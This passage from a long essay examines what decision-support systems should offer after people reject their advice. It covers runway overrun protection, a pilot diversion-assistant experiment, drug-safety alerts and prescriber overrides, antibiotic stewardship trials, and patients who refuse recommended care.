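| On the ground | The aircraft will run off the end | Applies maximum braking and repeats "max reverse" until the crew selects full reverse thrust |
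| On the ground, at 80 knots | The aircraft will still run off the end | Calls "keep max reverse" once |

The warnings in the air are meant to prompt a go-around. On the ground, ROPS recalculates the stopping point from the aircraft's actual deceleration. If that point moves back onto the runway, the brakes return to their normal setting. The pilots still have to apply reverse thrust, which directs engine power forwards to slow the aircraft.

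Unlike TCAS, ROPS doesn't have to detect whether the crew has refused its advice. It doesn't need their reason either. If the pilots select reverse thrust at touchdown, they can no longer go around, so ROPS stops giving go-around warnings. Otherwise, it stops them when the automatic brakes engage, at most five seconds after the main wheels touch down.

ROPS gives its braking instructions only once the aircraft is on the runway, so they don't compete with the advice to go around or look like approval of the landing. An offer of heart monitoring might look like approval to a doctor who is still deciding whether to order amiodarone. Crews who know that the aircraft will brake for them might still be more willing to land, but that would be because of the system's reputation, not because of anything it recommends on the approach.

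Braking harder and sooner can prevent an overrun or reduce its speed. Suppose an aircraft touches down at 140 knots with 1,000 metres of runway left. If it slows by 2 metres per second every second, it will run off the end at 67 knots. At 2.5, it will run off at about 27 knots, and at 3, it will stop with about 135 metres to spare. But at 140 knots it covers 72 metres each second, so a crew that hesitates for two seconds before braking will use up that margin. Automatic braking removes this delay. Jacob and colleagues also count a slower overrun as a benefit when ROPS can't prevent one.

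According to Airbus' *ROPS Presentation to CAAC* (2013), ROPS automatically applied maximum braking only on the A380 and A350, and only if the crew had armed the automatic brakes. On an A320, pilots who land despite the warning get another alert, which they can also ignore. Airbus' *Introduction to ROPS* (2015) shows that later versions start warning at 400 feet. They also include spoken instructions to brake.

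A 2020 EU regulation required a system of this kind on large commercial aircraft that received their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2025. Several manufacturers could not deliver in time, so the EU's aviation safety agency drafted a postponement (EASA, 2024). FlightGlobal reports a proposed new date of 1 July 2026, and Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) confirms that the requirement starts that year. Britain moved its date from 1 January to 30 June 2026, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Delayed applicability of Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROASS) requirement 26.205(a)* (2025).

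Regulators have not made automatic deceleration, the strongest part of the mitigation, compulsory. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CS 26 205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems* requires timely and unambiguous alerts in the air and on the ground, but leaves automatic deceleration to the manufacturer. The requirement applies only to new aircraft. In early 2026, ROPS was installed on 35% of Airbus's A320 family aircraft and 22% of its A330s.

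The field evidence comes from the manufacturer. Airbus (2016) describes an A380 crew who went around after a growing tailwind triggered an alert, and another crew who stopped safely on an icy runway after an alert to use maximum braking and reverse thrust. Airbus now calls ROPS a key contributor to a 20-year fall in landing overruns. But ROPS was still awaiting certification in mid-2009, so it can't explain the early part of that fall, and most of the fleet still lacks it. Airbus's 2026 brochure doesn't compare aircraft with and without the system, or give figures for how often crews land despite a warning. Without that data, we can't separate the overruns ROPS prevented by prompting crews to go around from those it prevented by helping them stop.

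### Ranking the airports

A flight diverts when it can't reach its planned destination, perhaps because of a technical failure, a sick passenger or bad weather. Software can help by ranking the airports within reach. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, which its developers described in 2009, does this for damaged aircraft. It estimates the risk of each site and route from how well the aircraft can still fly, the weather on the way, the approach, the runway, the emergency services at the site and the danger to people on the ground. The pilot gets a list in order of estimated risk, so a pilot who rejects the first option can look at the next.

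*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental diversion assistant that scores each airport against criteria such as the fuel that would remain on arrival, then adds the scores, giving some criteria more weight than others. An airport loses more points for missing a criterion than it gains for beating one by the same amount. Suppose fuel and crosswind have equal weight, and an airport gains one point for every 10% by which it beats a criterion and loses five for every 10% by which it falls short. An airport that beats the fuel criterion by 20% but misses the crosswind criterion by 10% scores −3, so it ranks below an airport that exactly meets both and scores 0.

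A pilot who thinks the crosswind is manageable can remove that criterion, which raises A's score to 2 and puts it first. Some pilots in the experiment edited the criteria this way when the assistant did not recommend the airport they favoured. Zhang and colleagues call this negotiation. The assistant learns more from it than from a bare refusal, because the edit shows which part of the ranking the pilot disputes.

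Negotiation can also create false confidence. Pilots who got the assistant to recommend their favourite airport took this as confirmation, although they had relaxed the criteria that counted against it. One pilot who couldn't get the recommendation they wanted thought further about the decision. An assistant could keep the relaxed criterion on screen next to the new ranking, so that the pilot still sees what the preferred airport lacks.

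### How a suggestion shapes the choice

A suggestion can influence pilots before they accept or reject it. In a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, airline pilots replanned flights with three versions of a planning tool. The simplest version let pilots sketch their own routes, and the most automated one also proposed a route. The version pilots used strongly affected which options they explored and chose, and an early suggestion could draw them towards a poor route.

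Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers. The pilots flew a simulated A320 with one of four versions of the diversion assistant, eight pilots to each version:

- The baseline showed a table of airports after an emergency, without advice.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports after an emergency and recommended up to three.
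- The continuous version marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. It never recommended an airport.
- The combined version marked problems during normal flight and made recommendations after an emergency.

Each pilot faced an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of the destination airport. They thought aloud, and the researchers recorded their decisions, their reasons and the time they took.

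The heart attack was supposed to make pilots disagree with the assistant. It happened over the sea on a flight from Tenerife to Munich, and the assistant recommended Casablanca. Four pilots who helped plan the experiment had said they would go to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who received no advice. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what pilots need after they reject an airport.

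The study provides more evidence on the opposite mistake, accepting a poor recommendation. In the last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the assistant recommended Hanover. It had no traffic data, so it couldn't account for the many other flights diverting to Hanover, which was running out of room. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the congestion.

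| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Chose Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations made the mistake significantly more common than in the baseline group (p = 0.02), but groups of eight pilots are too small to show by how much. The increases with the other two versions were not statistically significant. Choosing between the designs requires comparing recommendations with continuous support, and six mistakes against four is weak evidence (p = 0.30 by the test Zhang and colleagues used for the baseline comparison).

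An assistant's markings can also bias a decision, even when it recommends nothing. The assistant showed slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. Pilots with the baseline table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them.

Recommendations saved less time than one might expect. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster than the baseline group by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 seconds with continuous support, and 119 seconds with the combined version. The 85-second gain fell just short of statistical significance. After the heart attack, the combined group was 82 seconds faster than the group with recommendations alone, a difference that also fell just short of significance. When Hamburg closed, nobody had to hurry, and the versions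 made no clear difference to decision time.

Pilots using the combined version were fast in large part because they had prepared. Many had already picked Casablanca for an urgent case, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the same recommendation without that preparation had to check it first.

### Evaluating the pilot's own options

These results are relevant to Miller's proposal that decision tools should give evidence about the user's ideas instead of an answer. He imagines two friends. Bluster always announces the right decision and defends it, while Prudence asks what you intend to do, then gives evidence for and against it. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would rather consult, only three chose Bluster.

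Prudence comments on the pilot's plan instead of recommending one, so the pilot has no recommendation to reject. If the pilot proposed diverting to Faro for the sick passenger, Prudence would point out that Casablanca was ten minutes closer, but that continuing the journey would be easier from Faro. The pilot could then change the plan without backing down.

Working pilots were more divided than Miller's audience. In Zhang and colleagues' interviews, 11 pilots rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful, but 17 found them helpful or suggested adding them. All 32 pilots accepted the hints and markings, and 30 said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place. That benefit doesn't depend on who proposes the options, since even the baseline table provided it.

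Miller's approach also can't supply information that the software lacks. A pilot who proposed Hanover to an assistant with no traffic data would have received a favourable assessment and might have made the same mistake. The researchers told every participant at the start that the AI considered only what the table showed, but six of the eight pilots with recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A reminder beside the airport's name, such as "traffic not checked", might work better than a general warning, though the experiment did not test one.

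Users may also fail to think of a good option. Four pilots said that AI could point out suitable airports they did not know well. An assistant that evaluates only what the pilot proposes would lose this advantage. As a compromise, some participants suggested that the assistant show its own choice only after the pilot has made one independently. One compared this to good practice between captain and first officer, because a captain who speaks first may get agreement instead of a second opinion.

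If the pilot then rejects Hanover because diverted flights will fill it, the assistant should check whether other airports near Hamburg will also fill up before it recommends one. It also has to recalculate from the aircraft's current position. In the engine-failure scenario, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine before they chose an airport, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reorient themselves.

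A landing crew doesn't have time for all of this. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet per minute, an aircraft at 500 feet is about 43 seconds from the runway, and at 200 feet about 17. Where the better tools in Zhang and colleagues' experiment made a clear difference, they saved 82 to 119 seconds, so the saving alone was two to three times as long as the final 500 feet of an approach. A crew that asked at 200 feet for evidence for and against landing would be on the runway before they had weighed it. Blajev and Curtis recommend leaving as little of this decision as possible to the pilot's subjective judgement.

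With collision warnings, two crews must also choose compatible manoeuvres. If each crew evaluated its options separately, both might sensibly decide to descend.

Crews can do some of the evaluation earlier. The A380's braking system calculates a realistic landing distance while the crew is preparing the approach. If the runway is too short, they have time to consider another runway or a diversion. If pilots also decide then what would make them go around, they have less to decide at 500 feet, when a single instruction is more useful than a comparison.

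Preparation helps less when the emergency is not the one the crew expected. On the way to Hamburg, most of the pilots in the experiment had prepared for a problem that would force them to land quickly. Their plans were of little use when Hamburg's airport closed instead, because they had plenty of time and needed another airport near the city.

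## What works when a prescriber rejects a drug-safety recommendation?

A doctor who dismisses a drug warning usually has more time than a pilot on final approach, and any harm may take days to appear. Prescribing software could use that time to suggest an alternative. Researchers have run large trials of the initial advice, but they have far less evidence about what the software should do after a doctor rejects it.

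In most of these trials, the doctor orders a drug and the software shows a warning, sometimes with an alternative. That alternative is the software's primary recommendation, even though it comes after the doctor's order. A fallback would come only after the doctor rejects the alternative and keeps the original order.

### From order to override

When a doctor enters an order, the software uses fixed rules to check it against the patient's record, including allergies, age, kidney tests and other drugs, and shows an alert if a rule matches. At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, an outside supplier updates the rules every week. Between August 2019 and June 2020, 374,133 drug orders in the hospital's emergency department set off 39,286 alerts, or about one for every ten orders (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*).

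Some alerts interrupt the doctor, who must click a button or give a reason before continuing. Others are passive, like the warning in Seoul, which appears as a line of text before the doctor confirms the order and requires no response. When a doctor overrides a passive alert, the only record is the unchanged order, without the reason that an interruptive alert may leave on file.

A changed order doesn't always mean the doctor accepted the recommendation. Park and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts, and the software's log showed that doctors had overridden 200 and heeded 182. The researchers also counted an override whenever the same patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. By that definition, doctors had overridden 355 alerts, including at least 155 of the 182 logged as heeded. Software that relied on its log to decide when to offer a fallback would have missed those 155 overrides.

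The researchers picked the 20 drugs whose alerts doctors overrode most often, so the 92.9% override rate is not typical of the hospital. An earlier study there, based on the log alone, found a rate of 61.9%.

### How many overrides are justified?

Override rates are high for most types of alert, but the share of overrides that reviewers consider appropriate varies much more. Poly and colleagues found these ranges in their review of 23 studies:

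| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 12–87.5% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |

The 12% for kidney alerts comes from the study by Nanji and colleagues. That study is in the review's table, but the review's summary gives 27% as the lowest figure. Doctors in the study overrode kidney and allergy alerts almost equally often (78% and 77.4%), but the reviewers agreed with far more of the allergy overrides. The allergy alerts needed better rules, while doctors should have paid more attention to many of the kidney alerts.

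All five studies in the review that looked at patient harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects. So an override rate alone can't show whether a hospital should remove an alert or make doctors take it more seriously. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with alerts about allergies, duplicate drugs and the hospital's list of preferred drugs, because doctors are usually right to dismiss them.

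Too many irrelevant alerts cause alert fatigue, in which doctors dismiss even important warnings out of habit. In Seoul, the reviewers considered only 28 of the 382 alerts relevant to the patient, so a doctor who ignored all of them would have been right more than 92% of the time.

The doctors did only slightly better than that. They overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (96%) and 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%), so they could evidently tell the two apart to some extent. The reviewers' judgements are uncertain, though. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and only 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well.

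Timing contributes to alert fatigue. In a 2006 survey by Sittig and colleagues, 59% of primary care physicians said they were less likely to accept a routine health reminder when the patient had come with an acute problem. Some wanted to turn off alerts that appeared whenever they opened a chart. Fifteen years later, researchers in Boston built a blood-pressure alert that also appeared when a clinician opened a chart.

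### An alert that doctors postponed

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed how doctors in 15 primary care clinics used the Boston alert, which was for patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. The alert recommended starting a blood-pressure drug or raising the dose. It included ready-made orders for the drug and a blood test, and an optional order for an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. The researchers call it a hard stop because doctors had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. But any reason was enough, so doctors could soon move on without following the recommendation.

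It appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and postponed it to the next visit 182 times (14.6%). They gave these reasons for overriding:

| Reason | Number | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 22.7% |
| Will review chart | 188 | 15.1% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 14.4% |
| Other | 81 | 6.5% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 0.9% |

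None of the three most common reasons was disagreement with the advice. Samal and colleagues take them as a sign that doctors understood the recommendation and had sound clinical grounds for waiting. That is plausible, since one high reading may be a poor basis for a new prescription and the alert appeared before the doctor had spoken to the patient. But a doctor who just wanted to close the window could easily give the same reasons. One doctor asked in the comment box for the removal of an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

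Accepting the alert was not final either, because it only put the order in a basket for the doctor to sign. Doctors signed 33% to 39% of the accepted orders to start two common types of blood-pressure drug, but only 12% to 14% of those to raise the dose. They signed none of the orders for a specialist consultation.

Patients whose doctors saw the alert had a significantly greater fall in blood pressure than patients whose doctors did not, even though these counts make the alert look like a failure. Doctors also ordered treatment in line with the recommendation for 49.9% of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.6% in the other. Many apparently dismissed the window and then placed the order themselves later in the visit. If the software had treated every override as a final refusal and immediately proposed something weaker, it might have led some of these doctors away from the better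 treatment.

### After "will monitor"

When doctors reject a drug-interaction recommendation, they commonly choose reasons such as "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended". In both cases, the doctor proposes a mitigation without the software suggesting one first.

Hospitals can't assume that doctors will take the precautions they promise when they reject a recommendation. Slight and colleagues checked charts in Boston and found that doctors had skipped most of the monitoring they promised. In the blood-pressure study, choosing "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" closed the alert, but the published results don't include how often a second measurement followed.

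The comments doctors typed in that study were often more useful than the listed reasons. One doctor chose a substitute, planning to increase a different drug because the patient's potassium was high. Another chose a mitigation, planning to start at 5 mg and monitor carefully because the patient's potassium had risen on similar drugs before. Both already had a fallback, so the software only had to help them carry it out.

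Each common reason for rejecting a recommendation suggests a simple form of help. If a doctor chooses "will monitor", the software could prepare a blood test order with a date, then remind the doctor or a pharmacist if no result arrives. If the doctor chooses "will adjust dose", it could reopen the order at the dose. If the doctor promises to repeat a measurement, it could show a reminder before the doctor closes the visit. The doctor has already decided to do these things, so is less likely to refuse this help than a new proposal.

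Preparing the order isn't enough. Doctors in the blood-pressure study accepted the ready-made blood test in 28.2% of alerts but signed only 32.5% of the tests they had accepted. Ready-made orders can also go through by mistake. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seemed to have prescribed a drug unintentionally. One was discovered when a patient saw losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on a list of medicines and wrote that they had never taken it. A follow-up reminder avoids this problem because it doesn't place an order.

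Another kind of second step is to let the doctor postpone the alert, which brings back the original recommendation at the next visit, when the doctor may have more time. In 18 of the 182 cases the doctor postponed it again, sometimes over several visits. Some doctors may have postponed just to close the window, since that was the only way to do so without accepting the recommendation or giving a reason.

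### Is changing direction easier than stopping?

In 2003, David Bates and colleagues published ten rules for designing clinical decision support. Two of them concern refusal. They are that physicians "will strongly resist stopping" and that "Changing direction is easier than stopping", as reproduced in Cardiovascular Business' *Clinical Decision Support*. Bates later explained that physicians respond better when they have an option, according to HealthExec's *HCLF*.

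The cardiology resident, for example, still has a patient with a racing heart after being warned against amiodarone. If the warning also names a safer rhythm drug, the resident can continue treatment.

Another rule is to ask for additional information only when it is really needed. A 2016 trial by Meeker and colleagues compared an alert that offered alternatives with one that required a written explanation, and the results seem to contradict both pieces of advice.

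The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and lasted 18 months. It concerned antibiotics for colds, influenza, acute bronchitis and similar infections, which antibiotics do not help. All the clinicians received education about the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned the practices to receive any combination of three measures, or none:

- Suggested alternatives: when the clinician entered an antibiotic, the screen displayed other prescriptions, non-prescription medicines and leaflets for the patient.
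- Written justification: the clinician had to explain the prescription in writing.
- Peer comparison: a monthly email compared the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the clinicians who had the lowest rates.

*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of trials of such interventions, reports that written justification reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 percentage points more than in the control practices (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Peer comparison reduced it by 5.2 points. Suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect.

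Asking for a written justification put more pressure on clinicians than an ordinary box for reasons would. *How effective are social norms interventions* describes a pilot trial of the same three measures, in which clinicians knew that their explanation would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If they left the box empty, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". They could avoid both by cancelling the antibiotic. McLaughlin and Spiess warn that this kind of penalty for disagreement can push people into following bad advice. The danger was lower here because the advice was usually right, and the software suppressed the alert for patients with certain chronic illnesses that might justify an antibiotic.

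The alternatives may have failed because they didn't address why doctors were prescribing antibiotics. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the trial's protocol, starts from the possibility that clinicians already know the guidelines and prescribe antibiotics anyway. A doctor who prescribes them to satisfy a patient, or out of excessive caution, doesn't lack information about cough medicine. The alternatives also included no antibiotics, so a doctor determined to prescribe one would have seen them as an instruction to stop.

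In the pilot, suggesting alternatives may have worked better when the diagnosis was less clear. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that prescribing for infections that never need antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits, but none of the measures had a significant effect on it. Suggesting alternatives was associated with less prescribing for the other respiratory diagnoses and symptoms. But with three measures and several groups of diagnoses, one positive result could easily be chance.

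The researchers followed the practices for another year after switching the measures off. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| Group | When the measures ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
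| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Written justification had the largest effect relative to control during the trial, but its effect faded fastest. Its lead over the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, while peer comparison's fell from 9.4 to 5.5. After a year, only the peer-comparison group was still significantly below control. The researchers suggest that clinicians soon noticed when the justification prompts disappeared, whereas the peer-comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

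Many of the practices behind the 7.4% figure for suggested alternatives also had one or both of the other measures, so the alternatives can't account for the whole difference from the control group's 14.2%. The effect of a general list of alternatives was too small or too variable for a trial of 47 practices to detect, so the trial doesn't prove that alternatives are useless.

### Prompts that show the patient's own risk

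The INSPIRE trials in American hospitals tested a more specific alternative, and it worked. When a patient arrives with pneumonia, doctors must choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the cause. Many choose an extended-spectrum antibiotic in case the bacteria are resistant. These drugs can cause side effects and encourage further resistance. At the hospitals in the first INSPIRE trial, about half of pneumonia patients received one, but fewer than 4% of those tested had bacteria that required it.

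Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, randomly assigned 59 hospitals either to continue their usual programme for improving antibiotic use or to add prompts, extra education and feedback on prescribing. The prompt worked in four steps:

1. A doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic for pneumonia within 72 hours of admission, outside intensive care.
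2. The software estimated the patient's risk of infection with the bacteria that the drug was meant to cover. For vancomycin, that was MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus. The estimate drew on models built from the records of 199,903 earlier patients.
3. If the risk was below 10%, the prompt recommended a standard antibiotic.
4. The doctor could switch to one, ceftriaxone, with a single click, or override the prompt and continue.

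The main measure was days of extended-spectrum treatment per 1,000 patient-days during the first three days in hospital. Two such drugs given on the same day counted as two days of treatment.

| Measure | Usual programme | Prompts, education and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Days of treatment before the trial | 633.0 | 613.9 |
| Days of treatment during the trial | 615.2 | 428.5 |
| Patients transferred to intensive care | 6.9% | 6.7% |
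| Patients who later needed a broader antibiotic | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Average stay | 6.8 days | 7.1 days |

After accounting for differences between hospitals, the prompts and accompanying measures reduced extended-spectrum treatment by 28.4%. Intensive-care transfers and length of stay did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The main analysis excluded patients who moved to intensive care within two days of admission, some of whom might have been harmed by too weak an antibiotic. But the results hardly changed when the researchers included the patients transferred on the second day.

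The prompt changed few prescriptions. Doctors who saw it switched 591 of 4,718 patients (12.5%) to a standard antibiotic. Most of the improvement came before the prompt appeared. Doctors in the prompt hospitals chose an extended-spectrum drug first for 26.1% of patients, compared with 35.5% in the other hospitals. Across 22,782 patients, that difference is about 2,150 people, more than three times as many as switched after a prompt.

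Doctors seem to have changed their prescribing habits rather than avoided the prompt by recording a different reason for the antibiotic, since pneumonia was the recorded reason for about 80% of pneumonia patients in both groups. Gohil and colleagues can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the education and feedback, but they think the prompts mattered a great deal because prescribing fell within three months, faster than education usually works. The feedback is another plausible cause. It let hospitals discuss individual doctors' prescribing with them, much as the emails did in the trial by Meeker and colleagues.

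Gohil and colleagues suggest several reasons for the success. The prompt addressed the doctor's worry by estimating the risk for that patient. A panel of experts had set the 10% threshold, so doctors did not each have to decide how much risk was acceptable. The estimate also stayed in the patient's record. Clinicians often worry that a record will show them ignoring a machine, but this one could protect a doctor who followed the prompt and chose the standard drug if the infection later turned out to be resistant.

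The INSPIRE prompt also fits Bates's rule better than the list of cold remedies. It suggested a different antibiotic, so the doctor could still treat the infection. The recommendation was usually sound too. The software classified more than 96% of patients as low risk, and fewer than 2% of those had a positive culture for a resistant organism. That is a much better record than that of the Seoul alerts, yet doctors still refused the substitute seven times out of eight.

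Prompts had similar effects on other infections. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) reports that they reduced extended-spectrum antibiotic treatment by 17.4% in a companion trial with 127,403 patients. Two later trials covered abdominal infections and skin and soft tissue infections (NIH Collaboratory, *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics*, 2025). Across the four trials, the initial reductions ranged from 17% to 35% (MacKenzie, *Extended-Spectrum Antibiotic Prescription Reduced With Help of Stewardship Prompt*). Use of the drugs after the third day also fell, by 11% for urinary infections and about 20% for the others. A better first choice therefore seems to reduce use of these drugs for the rest of the hospital stay.

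Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, looked back at the 36,861 cancer patients in the four trials. The prompts reduced extended-spectrum treatment by 27% for pneumonia, 24% for urinary and abdominal infections, and 17% for skin infections, even though doctors might be expected to resist such advice most strongly for cancer patients, whose immune systems may be weak. Intensive-care transfers, readmissions and deaths in hospital were similar with and without prompts. Too few patients had a severe shortage of infection-fighting white cells to draw a conclusion about them. Doctors could override the prompt because of such a shortage or for any other reason.

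### What happens when the software blocks the order

A hard stop produces more immediate compliance than a prompt, but it can keep a patient from getting a drug they need. In 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a near hard stop on orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the near hard stop or to usual practice, and counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

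The hard stop succeeded in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) under the usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

Four delays in 194 alerts is about one in fifty. Whether that is too many depends on how many serious bleeds the hard stop prevented, which the count of changed orders can't show. The ten-minute limit may make the hard stop look more effective than it was. In Seoul, many doctors dropped an order after an alert and re-entered it within 48 hours, and some Philadelphia clinicians may have done the same after more than ten minutes.

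Blocking an order removes an option without offering an alternative. That causes little difficulty if another antibiotic would work. But a patient who needs both warfarin and the blocked antibiotic at once needs a safer way to take them together, such as a lower dose of warfarin with frequent tests of how fast the blood clots. A system that offered this when the clinician objected could let urgent treatment go ahead while managing the risk of bleeding.

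### The missing second offer

These trials compare different first offers, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a second offer helps after the doctor has refused the first. In INSPIRE, a doctor who declined ceftriaxone could proceed with the original order. In the trial by Meeker and colleagues, suggested alternatives appeared as soon as the clinician entered an antibiotic, not after the clinician had rejected other advice. A set-valued policy also acts before the refusal, because it lists several good treatments from the start.

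In INSPIRE, doctors kept the extended-spectrum drug for 4,127 patients after seeing the prompt. If doctors had then been offered a fallback and accepted it for one in seven of these patients, the fallback would have reached as many patients as the one-click switch to ceftriaxone did.

For vancomycin, a suitable fallback might be to start the drug, test a nasal swab for MRSA, and stop if the result is negative. As part of ordinary care, both groups of hospitals in the trial already taught doctors to use this test and had programmes for narrowing treatment once laboratory results came back. The trial therefore can't show whether offering this fallback at the moment of refusal would shorten treatment.

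The acceptance rate for such an offer is hard to predict because the 12.5% figure comes from everyone who saw the prompt, while a fallback would go only to prescribers who had just said no. They might be more stubborn than average, or they might welcome a plan that let them keep the drug for a day or two. Doctors readily promise to monitor when they override an alert, so many would probably accept a mitigation in principle, but the missing tests in the Boston charts suggest that fewer would carry it out.

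A second offer also takes time and attention. If the Seoul emergency department had added one after every override, and doctors had overridden 60% of the 39,286 alerts, they would have seen more than 23,000 extra messages in under a year. Most would have concerned irrelevant warnings. The assistant should therefore make a second offer only when the alert is of a kind that is usually right, a refusal could cause serious harm, and a practical mitigation exists. If a kind of alert is often wrong, its rules should be improved before a second offer is added.

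Better prediction could reduce the number of bad alerts. Park and colleagues recommend machine learning for this, and INSPIRE's risk models, built from past records, show that software can make its advice much more specific to the patient. But more accurate first advice doesn't help a doctor who has already refused it. Even the recent studies by Samal and colleagues (2025) and Gohil and colleagues (2026) measure how doctors respond to the first recommendation. After a refusal, an AI system could read the doctor's typed reason, such as the note about high potassium, and prepare the order the doctor describes. To justify this extra step, its developers would have to show that patients received safer treatment than if the override had simply gone through.

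Hospitals could test whether software increases monitoring after an override, and the trial wouldn't have to be very large. When a doctor overrides an interaction alert and promises to monitor the patient, the software could, at random, either close the alert as usual or prepare the monitoring test and follow it up. If monitoring happens in 36% of cases now, as in the Boston charts, about 200 overrides in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 50%. The trial would need more overrides if a few doctors accounted for many of them. The researchers would also have to track bleeding, kidney damage and other harms, because a completed blood test protects the patient only if somebody acts on the result.

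## What should follow when a patient refuses the recommended care?

Unlike a doctor who overrides a drug alert, a patient who refuses treatment is deciding about their own body, and clinicians generally have to accept the decision even if they think it unwise. Hospitals have therefore had to work out what to offer next, and researchers have compared the results for patients who leave before finishing intravenous antibiotics. AI assistants now get similar refusals from people at home, who may have nobody else advising them.

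### What a clinician owes a patient who says no

A patient's refusal of care is informed if the patient has capacity and knows what the care offers and what may happen without it. Capacity is the ability to understand the relevant information, weigh it and reach a decision. The BMA (2024), Britain's doctors' association, says that for consent to be valid, patients must also be free from undue pressure and know that they can refuse.

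There is a limit to how hard a clinician can push a patient to accept care. The General Optical Council's *Refusing or withdrawing consent* tells opticians in Britain to explain the consequences of a refusal, but warns that consent may not be valid if the patient agrees only because of pressure. Collision-avoidance equipment such as TCAS has no such limit, since nobody would object if its alerts pressured a crew into climbing.

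The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent*, the equivalent guidance for doctors, allows them to check a patient's understanding if a choice seems out of character, but they must not assume that a patient lacks capacity just because the decision seems unwise. If a patient requests a treatment and the doctor still thinks after discussion that it would not serve the patient's needs, the doctor should not provide it, but should explain why and explore other options. So a patient can refuse any treatment but cannot insist on a particular replacement, and the same is true of a user under an assistant's safety floor.

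*A step-by-step approach to patients leaving against medical advice* describes what emergency doctors should do before a patient leaves. The doctor explains the benefits of staying and the risks of leaving, including death or permanent disability where they apply, then checks that the patient has understood and leaves time for questions. If the patient still refuses, the doctor asks what they want from treatment and works out an alternative plan with them. Such a plan is second-best, but not necessarily substandard care. Some ethicists have described refusing to provide one as abandonment.

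### Leaving hospital before the antibiotics are finished

People who inject drugs can develop bacterial infections of the blood, bones, joints and heart valves. The standard treatment for the most serious of these is four to six weeks of intravenous antibiotics. Hospitals often consider these patients unsuitable for intravenous treatment at home, so they have to stay, and many leave early. Doctors could send them home with antibiotic tablets, but some assumed that the patients wouldn't take them. In *Oral antibiotics work, shorten hospital stays for IV drug users with infections*, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, Michael Durkin, one of the researchers, said that doctors had seen leaving partway through treatment as little different from abandoning it altogether.

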